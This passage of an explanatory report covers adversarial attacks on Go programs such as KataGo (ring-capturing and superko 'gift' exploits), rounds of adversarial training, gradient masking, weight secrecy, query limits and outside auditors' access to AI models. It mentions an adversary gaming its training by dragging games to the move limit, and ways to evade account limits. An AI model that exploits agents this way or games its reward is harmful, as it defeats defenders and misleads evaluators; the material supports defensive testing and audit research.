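Even a perfect reading of the weights might not give the attacker anything new. Tit-for-tat's complete strategy fits in two lines, but a table of a Go network's moves would need an entry for each of about $10^{172}$ positions. An attacker with query access can already look up any entry by running the network. To find an exploit faster, they would need a short description of the network's mistakes, such as "it counts the liberties of a ring more than once". No language model has yet produced such a description for a Go network. KataGo would now be a poor test, because a model could reproduce the cyclic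 exploit from published accounts.

Tree search adds another difficulty, because it can overrule the network's first choice of move. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, compared networks whose weights a language model had written with players that used the same evaluation but looked two moves ahead. The players that looked ahead won every game. A little search also stopped the passing exploit against KataGo. An attacker who read a weakness from the weights would therefore still have to play against the full program to learn whether search removes it.

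## Do defended agents withstand new attacks made without their weights?

Researchers have tested several defences on strong Go programs, and each defended program lost to a new adversary that could query its network but not see its weights. Most of the defences stopped the attacks they were built against, and some also made new attacks much harder when the victim searched thousands of positions per move.

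### Teaching KataGo about rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They wrote these positions by hand, based on the adversary's strategy, and later added others that online players had found. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent. They left the other games unchanged to preserve KataGo's strength in normal play.

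The original adversary gradually stopped working. By May 2023, it won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits per move, though its true win rate could have been as high as about 7%.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much as its original training, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. Each gain in win rate took more compute than against the undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues think that with much more adversarial training, KataGo might take too much compute to exploit.

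In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used the same attack method, with the same query access, against later KataGo networks that had trained on rings for more than twice as long. Their adversaries searched 600 visits per move.

One adversary, trained against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, found a weakness unrelated to rings. Go's superko rule forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo unnecessarily lets it capture two stones and then has to capture one in return. The superko rule forbids that capture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although Tseng and colleagues estimate that the network is superhuman at 64 visits.

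KataGo's developer investigated the gift attack and reported in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same whichever version of the superko rule applies. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, and similar shapes are usually harmless, so his best guess is that the network never learned the exception. The damage is only two or three moves away, so search can detect it more easily than a cyclic attack.

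Cyclic attacks remained the bigger problem. After further training, a cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and the gift attack to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512.

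Tseng and colleagues then trained a cyclic adversary from 2023 for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. It learned to make KataGo form larger rings, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took less than 1% of the compute used to train the victim, though an attacker without the older adversary would have had to train that too.

People can also use the new strategy. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original attack, beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts. He found the gift attack harder. He made it work when KataGo used a single visit, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

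### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could add positions only after somebody had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues' next defence automated the search for attacks. It started with the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and each round had two steps:

1. Train KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stops improving. About 18% of the games are against the adversary, and the rest are self-play.
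2. Train the adversary against the new KataGo until it wins most of its games at a chosen number of visits, or until it has used up its compute.

Over nine rounds, training KataGo to defend itself took 282 GPU-days, far less than the 5,114 it took to train the adversaries. In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. It remained clearly superhuman at ordinary Go, though slightly weaker than before.

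The adversary from the ninth round, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversary had trained only against victims using at most 512 visits.

This adversary had an unusual advantage, because it descended from adversaries that had trained against every earlier version of the defended network. Tseng and colleagues so trained two more adversaries against only the final version. One started from an early stage of the original adversary, before it had learned to use rings. It still learned to use them and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but the project's page *Iterated adversarial training* gives its win rate at 4,096 visits as 4%. The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

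The 81% attack took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the 28,296 GPU-days behind its victim. That percentage understates the attack's compute relative to the defence, because most of the victim's total went into KataGo's original training. The defence itself, including the adversaries it trained against, took about 6,600 GPU-days, so the attack took about a fifth as much.

KataGo's developer offers a plausible reason why nine rounds weren't enough. Fights around rings differ in features such as the size of the ring, whether the group inside it is safe, and how many liberties each group has. These combine into a huge number of situations, and an adversary that finds one or two mistakes gains little from finding others. The defended network then trains on many examples of those mistakes and few of the rest.

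The variants are about equally easy for a human to handle. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against these ring attacks almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring itself.

### Replacing the network

The KataGo networks in these experiments are convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that this could explain why the networks have trouble with rings. A vision transformer can combine information from distant points in a single layer.

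Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer to play Go through self-play, which took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it is slightly superhuman at 65,536 visits. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It also did well against a convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained in a similar way, so the attack wasn't specific to transformers.

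The experiment shows that the weakness can occur without convolution. It is weaker evidence about how well a transformer could resist attacks after training on rings, because this one had no such training. Tseng and colleagues also cite work on ResTNet, which combines convolution with a transformer. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

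KataGo has since adopted transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. There doesn't appear to be a published attack on these networks, or on the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left the larger convolutional networks out because supporting them would have required extra engineering. The win rates they report may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could beat KataGo today.

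### How far queries went

The table compares the main attacks on defended networks. Visit counts are for the victim. The last column is the total compute used to produce the adversary, including any older adversary it started from, divided by the total compute used to produce the victim.

| Defended network | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
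| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New, from an early adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | New, from the cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
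| Vision transformer | Cyclic, trained further | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The 467% is high mainly because the transformer had trained only briefly. The same calculation gives 10% for the original attack on the undefended KataGo, below Wang and colleagues' upper limit of 14%.

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the defences withstands adaptive attacks, which are developed against a defence already in place. Attackers needed only query access to beat each defence. If outsiders can run a defended agent on positions of their choice, a developer can't assume it is safe just because they don't have its weights.

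The defences did help victims that search a lot. Before any defence, the original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The two new adversaries trained against the ninth-round network won no more than 5%, and their training had stopped making progress. The ninth-round adversary still found a ring attack that works at high visits, but only after 7,337 GPU-days of training in total.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary against the undefended KataGo, starting from that victim's own weights. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had clearly improved. The adversary might have improved with more training, and one run is little evidence, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' preference for random starting weights.

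### When a test with the weights fails

To a developer who relied on that run alone, KataGo would have looked safe from an attack that wins 97% of games without access to the weights. More access doesn't guarantee a better attack, because the attacker still has to use it well.

In observation attacks, a defence can also make the victim's gradients useless without making the victim any harder to fool. The toy victim from earlier, which picks action 1 with probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, shows how. Write $z$ for the sum $w \cdot x + b$, and suppose that a developer multiplies it by 100 before turning it into a probability. The victim still prefers the same action for every input. The gradient that an attacker would use to make action 1 less likely is now

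$$\nabla_x \big[-\log \sigma(100z)\big] = -100\,\big(1 - \sigma(100z)\big)\, w$$

In the earlier example, the original victim chose action 1 with 99% probability, so $z$ was about 4.6. After the change, $z$ is about 460 and $1 - \sigma(460)$ is about $10^{-200}$, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The computed gradient is therefore exactly zero, so a fast gradient sign attack leaves the observation unchanged and the victim appears perfectly robust.

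The weakness is still there, though. The best shift to the input still lowers $z$ by about 11, from 4.6 to below −6, and the victim now switches to the other action with near certainty.

An attacker without the weights could find this shift by training a substitute on the victim's chosen actions. The substitute would learn roughly the same direction $w$, and its own gradients wouldn't vanish. A tester with the weights could find it too, by taking the gradient of $z$ instead of the final probability, but only if they noticed the vanishing gradient.

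This problem is called gradient masking, and one way to check for it is to give the attack more steps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raises the number of steps from 10 to as many as 500 in attacks on image classifiers. Two of the older defences it tested did much worse as the gradients became more informative. Extra steps can help when a gradient is faint or misleading at first, but not when it stays at zero.

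Repeating the attack with a substitute's gradients is therefore worthwhile. If this does more damage than using the victim's own gradients, as in some of He and colleagues' Pong tests, the tester should fix the white-box attack before drawing conclusions.

A defence may also stop one kind of attack but not others. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle of defences and new attacks in the wider research on adversarial attacks. Adversarial training countered single-step attacks, so researchers developed multi-step ones. Defensive distillation countered those but failed against later attacks.

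### When a test without the weights fails

A failed black-box attack doesn't show that a victim is safe. In rounds five, six and eight of the automated defence, the adversaries did badly whenever KataGo used 16 or more visits. A developer who stopped after round eight might have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked, because the ninth-round adversary beat all of the earlier networks, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues think that the three earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked somewhat. Two of them also had relatively little training.

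Progress in these runs is hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary, for example, improved late at high visits, so an attack that has stalled may still improve.

Tseng and colleagues define a victim's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without using more compute per move than the victim. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this robustness, because another attack may need less compute. Its win rate gives a lower limit on the victim's exploitability. A failed attack leaves the true values of both unknown.

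An attacker with the weights can play a copy of the victim and win half the games without any training, so a 50% win rate at equal search doesn't reveal a weakness. Even an ordinary opponent, the undefended KataGo, won 66% of games against the ninth-round network when both used 4,096 visits, more than the ninth-round adversary's 59%. The adversary's result reveals a weakness because the adversary used only 600 visits and a much smaller network.

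### A test with a stated budget

These results suggest how a developer could test a new defence. For a network like KataGo's from May 2024, which took about 41,500 GPU-days to train, a thorough test might use 10,000 GPU-days, or 24% of that. The budget would cover six adversaries:

| The adversary starts from | GPU-days with queries only | GPU-days with activations as well | What a similar attack took |
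|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest known adversary | 500 | 500 | 293 (larger rings) |
| An early adversary that doesn't yet use rings | 2,000 | 2,000 | about 1,700 (gift attack) |
| Random weights | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,223 (original cyclic attack) |

Starting from a known adversary takes the least compute to check whether a defence has only stopped one version of an attack. The other starting points take more compute but are more likely to reveal a new kind of weakness. The adversaries in the third column would also read the victim's internal activations, as in the football experiment. Because each pair has the same starting point and the same compute, the test would also provide the comparison missing in Go.

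The full procedure could look like this:

1. Fix the victim exactly as users will meet it, including its search visits and rule settings. One adversary that beat the ninth-round network began by passing several times. When it played Black, this worked only because a KataGo setting stopped the victim from passing in return and winning at once.
2. Play all known adversaries against the victim. This costs little, and if one of them still wins, the defence has failed before the expensive part begins. If they all lose, that says little about new attacks, as the May 2024 network showed.
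3. Train the six adversaries, increasing the victim's search gradually as in the original cyclic attack. If the attacker could alter the victim's observations in real use, spend part of the budget on observation attacks, using both the victim's gradients and a substitute's.
4. Look at how each adversary wins. At one stage, 59% of the gift adversary's training games reached the move limit, because it had learned to drag them out. Tseng and colleagues worried that it might be collecting wins from unfinished positions that it would have lost. They began to count such games as losses, and after a further penalty the adversary stopped prolonging them.
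5. Play several hundred games at each of several search levels, including the one that users will meet and some well above it. For comparison, let a copy of the victim play the same games with the adversary's compute per move. An adversary that does much better than the copy has found a weakness.
6. Report the compute, the kind of access and the win rate of every adversary, including the ones that failed.

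Six training runs can't cover every kind of weakness, so a low-compute search for bad positions would be a useful addition. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which needs neither gradients nor a trained adversary. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different kinds of failure instead of refining one. That could help with rings, where each adversary tends to settle on a single variant. A bad position matters less if no opponent can bring it about, but the tester could use the positions MADRID finds as starting points for further adversaries.

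If every attack fails, the developer can say that 10,000 GPU-days of attacks with these kinds of access didn't beat the victim at the search levels tested. An attacker who uses more compute, or a method that isn't on the list, could still succeed.

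## Does keeping the weights secret protect a deployed agent?

Keeping the weights secret makes an agent slower and more expensive to attack, mainly because the attacker can't run the agent on their own computer. Secrecy doesn't remove the agent's weaknesses, and it gives little protection once someone has found the same weakness in a public program.

### What an operator gains

Suppose a company hosts a Go program that anyone can play online, but never publishes the network. An attacker can't compute the network's gradients, read its activations or start training from a copy of it. Every training game also must go through the company's servers, so the company can limit the number of games, record each one and close suspicious accounts.

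An adversary in training would probably stand out in those records. The cyclic adversary plays at about novice level, yet sometimes beats a superhuman program by more than 100 points. Tseng and colleagues suggest using this kind of information in "stateful" defences, which would update the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, but they haven't tested the idea.

### Why secrecy may not be enough

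The attacks that beat KataGo and its defended successors never used the weights, but they did need millions of queries. A company that hosts its program can refuse to answer that many. It loses that control if it sells the program for customers to run on their own machines, even if it hides the weights.

An attacker could also learn an exploit on an open system and then use it on a closed one, as Wang and colleagues warn. Tseng and colleagues report that the cyclic attack works against FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Go programs whose developers keep them closed. So far, the danger comes mostly from people who understand the exploit, because the trained adversary transfers poorly. A person may need only a few games, so limiting the number of games wouldn't stop them.

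Finally, the weights may not stay secret. Papernot (2018) points out in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that an insider could leak a model, or someone could extract it from a device that runs it. Extraction is especially relevant to robots and cars, which may carry their policies on board. Casper and colleagues add that software licences can force a company to publish its work. They say this happened to Tesla's Autopilot in 2019 and made it easier for a Tencent laboratory to test the system. But a licence that covers program code doesn't necessarily cover trained weights, and neither paper documents a leak of a game-playing policy.

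### A lock without a replaceable key

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography dating from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. The paper accepts that a defender may keep a small secret, but the defender should be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker should not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system.

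A policy's weights are much harder to replace than an encryption key if they leak. A computer can generate a new key in a fraction of a second, but the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train. A replacement might also have the same weakness, since several separately trained Go programs do. Every move a policy plays also reveals something about its weights. Recovering all of KataGo's weights from its moves would be impractical, but an attacker only needs to find out what the program does wrong.

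The comparison with cryptography is limited, though, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, whereas none of the defences researchers have tested on Go programs withstood new attacks. A developer therefore can't choose a design that is known to be safe to publish. Keeping the weights secret at least makes successful attacks harder, which Papernot notes is largely what real-world security is about.

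Under Kerckhoffs's principle, developers can keep an agent's weights secret but should test it as if attackers had them. Carlini and colleagues argue that an agent that withstands a white-box evaluation will also withstand black-box attacks, but that the reverse isn't true. This holds only if the evaluation uses strong attacks, since a white-box attack can fail simply because the victim's gradients have vanished.

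### Better information or more games?

Releasing the weights helps an attacker in two ways. The attacker can learn more from each game by reading the victim's activations, and can play unlimited games against a local copy. The football experiment measured only the first benefit. Adversaries that read the activations needed about a tenth as much training as those that didn't.

Suppose a hosted football opponent makes 10 decisions a second and the attacker can play only one game at a time. Fifty million timesteps would take about 58 days. The table compares this with a local copy running at 700 decisions a second, roughly the speed at which Gleave and colleagues trained against simulated robots on four processor cores.

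| Training needed | Hosted opponent | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million timesteps, without activations | 58 days | 20 hours |
| 5 million timesteps, with activations | 6 days | 2 hours |

A local copy cuts the time needed from 58 days to 20 hours, even if the attacker never inspects its internals. Reading the activations saves another 18 hours. Football may run more slowly than the robot simulations, but an attacker with a local copy can also use more processors.

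The training time saved by using the victim's activations matters most when each game is slow to run. Suppose an attacker trains against a physical robot, and each attempt lasts 30 seconds plus a minute to reset the robot. At 10 decisions a second, 50 million timesteps would take about 167,000 attempts and 174 days. Five million would take about 17,000 attempts and 17 days, with far less wear on the robot. If the attacker has an accurate simulator, most of this advantage disappears.

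Games against a local copy can also take a lot of compute if the victim searches before each move. Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, so a tenfold reduction would save about 2,000. But nobody has shown that using the victim's activations would produce any saving in Go, and some of the saving in football may have come from seeing the victim's next action before it happened.

### What each kind of release allows

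A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table shows what an outside attacker can do with each form of release and how directly researchers have tested this.

| Form of release | Attacks it allows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Attacks using gradients or activations, training from a copy of the network, and everything below | Direct tests in football and Atari. The successful Go attacks used only queries. |
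| Downloadable program with hidden weights | Unlimited games and queries, and attempts to extract the weights | Direct tests in Go, where Wang and colleagues used no more access than this |
| Hosted service that returns probabilities | A limited number of queries, which the attacker can use to train a substitute or estimate gradients | Tests on commercial prediction services and Atari agents, but no Go adversary trained this way |
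| Hosted opponent that shows only its moves | Training through play, if the operator allows enough games, and known exploits | A human expert beat a hosted Go bot. Adversaries trained through play beat simulated robots, but without a limit on games. |
| Private system with no contact before the real game | Exploits developed on other programs | Weak transfer by the trained Go adversary and mixed results in Atari |

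For Go, the attacker's position changes most between the second and third rows. Someone with a downloadable program can run every successful Go attack described so far, so hiding its weights would stop none of them. Moving the program to a server would make training a new adversary much harder. How much harder is an estimate, because no published experiment appears to have trained an adversary from scratch against a hosted opponent that limits the number of games.

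### Slowing the attacker down

The simplest defence is to limit how many games each account can play. Training the cyclic attack took about a million games, which would take 36 years at the pace of Wang and colleagues' account on a public server. But an attacker with 100 accounts could play that many in just over four months, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. It also inconveniences honest users who play a lot, and doesn't stop someone who already knows an exploit.

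An operator could also make the victim's play more random. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, because the attacker can know the probabilities without knowing the next draw. This randomness can disrupt an attack that relies on a long sequence of moves. If a trap requires eight particular replies and the victim plays each with 90% probability, all eight occur only 43% of the time.

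A victim that chooses its moves at random follows a fixed policy, so an attacker can still train against it. Randomness may not help against the cyclic attack either, because a random move would rarely save the ring of stones. Random moves also make the program weaker in ordinary games.

Choosing a program at random for each game might work better. If an operator chose among KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo with equal probability, the existing cyclic adversary's average win rate would fall from 97% to about 36%. But the operator would have to maintain three programs, two of them weaker than KataGo. An attacker could also train a new adversary against all three, and a human could try the ring strategy on any of them.

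More search is better supported as a defense, since it lowered the Go adversaries' win rates. But it slows the program down, and the original cyclic adversary still won most of its games when KataGo searched for over an hour per move.

Search also increases the compute needed to train an adversary. When Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the network from the ninth round of defence, raising the victim's visits from 256 to 1,024 took slightly more than four times the compute, largely because the training games needed more compute to play. An attacker with a local copy has to supply the compute for the victim's search, but the operator supplies it if the victim is hosted, which is another reason to limit games.

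Frequent updates can make an adversary obsolete, depending largely on what they change. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the strongest KataGo network also worked well on a network from about a quarter of the way through its training, though not on a much earlier one. Ordinary training can therefore leave a weakness in place for a long time. Updates aimed at a known attack work much better, as the nine-round experiment showed.

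Those updates also took far less compute than training the adversaries. An operator who records games could collect examples of a new attack and train on them, much as KataGo's developers did. The operator can then update a hosted agent for everyone at once, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep using the old copy.

An attacker who needs 58 days to train against a hosted opponent would have particular trouble if that opponent changed every week. Nobody has measured how much such frequent updates protect an agent. Each update also needs testing, which is a serious burden in safety-critical systems.

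### Do white-box methods favour the defender?

Casper and colleagues argue that research on white-box attacks helps developers more than attackers, because developers always have their agents' weights and outsiders usually don't. They also expect limits on how long outsiders can train against an agent. On this view, developers can use white-box methods to find and fix weaknesses before release.

The developer of a hosted agent with secret weights can already play unlimited games against it, so using its activations would mainly save computation. If the football result carried over, the developer could run about ten white-box attacks with the compute needed for one black-box attack. The extra attempts could help, because several adversaries in Tseng and colleagues' experiments got stuck on weak strategies, and another attempt might have found a better one.

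A developer who finds a weakness still has to fix it, along with every other serious one, because an attacker needs only one. In Go, fixing one version of the ring attack repeatedly left others that worked. Casper and colleagues found no clear evidence that training against white-box adversaries makes an agent more robust than training against black-box ones.

If the developer releases the weights openly, attackers can use the same white-box methods as the developer. They also move second, and Papernot argues that in security generally, an attacker's job is usually easier when the defender has to commit to an approach first. Theft gives attackers the same advantages, but the developer may not know about it and may keep assuming that attackers have only black-box access.

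Open release also lets outsiders look for weaknesses and report them, but finding one can take a dedicated attack. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professional players used it to analyse games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its ring weakness before they trained an adversary to do so. Public access made their research much easier, and they then gave game records to KataGo's main developer for use in training.

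### What outside auditors can see

An outside auditor has some of the same difficulties as an attacker, but the developer can remove them by giving the auditor access to the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need this white-box access. With a finite number of queries, an auditor can show that a failure exists but can't rule out others. Gradients can make the search for failures more efficient, and studying the model's internals may provide evidence that some failures are unlikely. Auditors with the weights can also train the model further to look for harmful abilities that don't normally appear in its behavior.

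Most of their evidence comes from image and language models. For reinforcement learning, they cite the football experiment, which is evidence about how quickly an adversary learns. In Go, attackers found serious weaknesses with query access alone, so an auditor without the weights could have found them too, given enough compute.

Some auditors think black-box access is enough. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a practising auditor, argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, not why. She tests systems on all the historical data she can get, which shows how they treated real people. She thinks engineers should find the cause, and that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest.

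Her approach makes sense for questions such as whether a hiring system discriminates. It is less suited to an agent whose opponents look for its mistakes, because past games may not contain the situations a determined attacker would create. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through years of ordinary games until researchers trained an attacker, which took only queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit and that the need for stronger access depends on the context.

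Developers may refuse more access because auditors could leak a valuable model, or find problems that damage the developer's reputation and expose it to legal claims. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another, and that supervising an evaluation takes staff time. Even a model's output probabilities can reveal details of its size and design.

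A developer can reduce the risk of leaks without limiting auditors to black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues propose an interface that lets auditors run white-box methods on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Auditors could also work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. The interface needs careful design because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some internal numbers. For a game-playing agent, it could return the final layer's activations at every step, as in the football experiment, and the developer could still limit the number of games.

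Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models often had only black-box access and only days to run their tests. In 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes deeper access in some tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, and in pilots with Apollo and another non-profit, METR. But developers still decided how much access to give, and they rarely gave access to model internals.

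The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in abilities might call for grey-box access, which gives some view of the model's internals. They would reserve full white-box access for cases such as a step change in abilities or a release decision that depends on the results. Auditors could repeat the football attack with grey-box access, since it includes activations.

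These proposals concern general-purpose AI models, but the time limits would matter for a game-playing agent too. If the agent made 10 decisions a second and the auditor could play only one game at a time, a week would allow about 6 million timesteps. In football, adversaries that read the victim's activations did as well after that many timesteps as adversaries without that access did after 50 million. A developer who didn't want to share activations could give the auditor a similar advantage by running ten copies of the agent at once.
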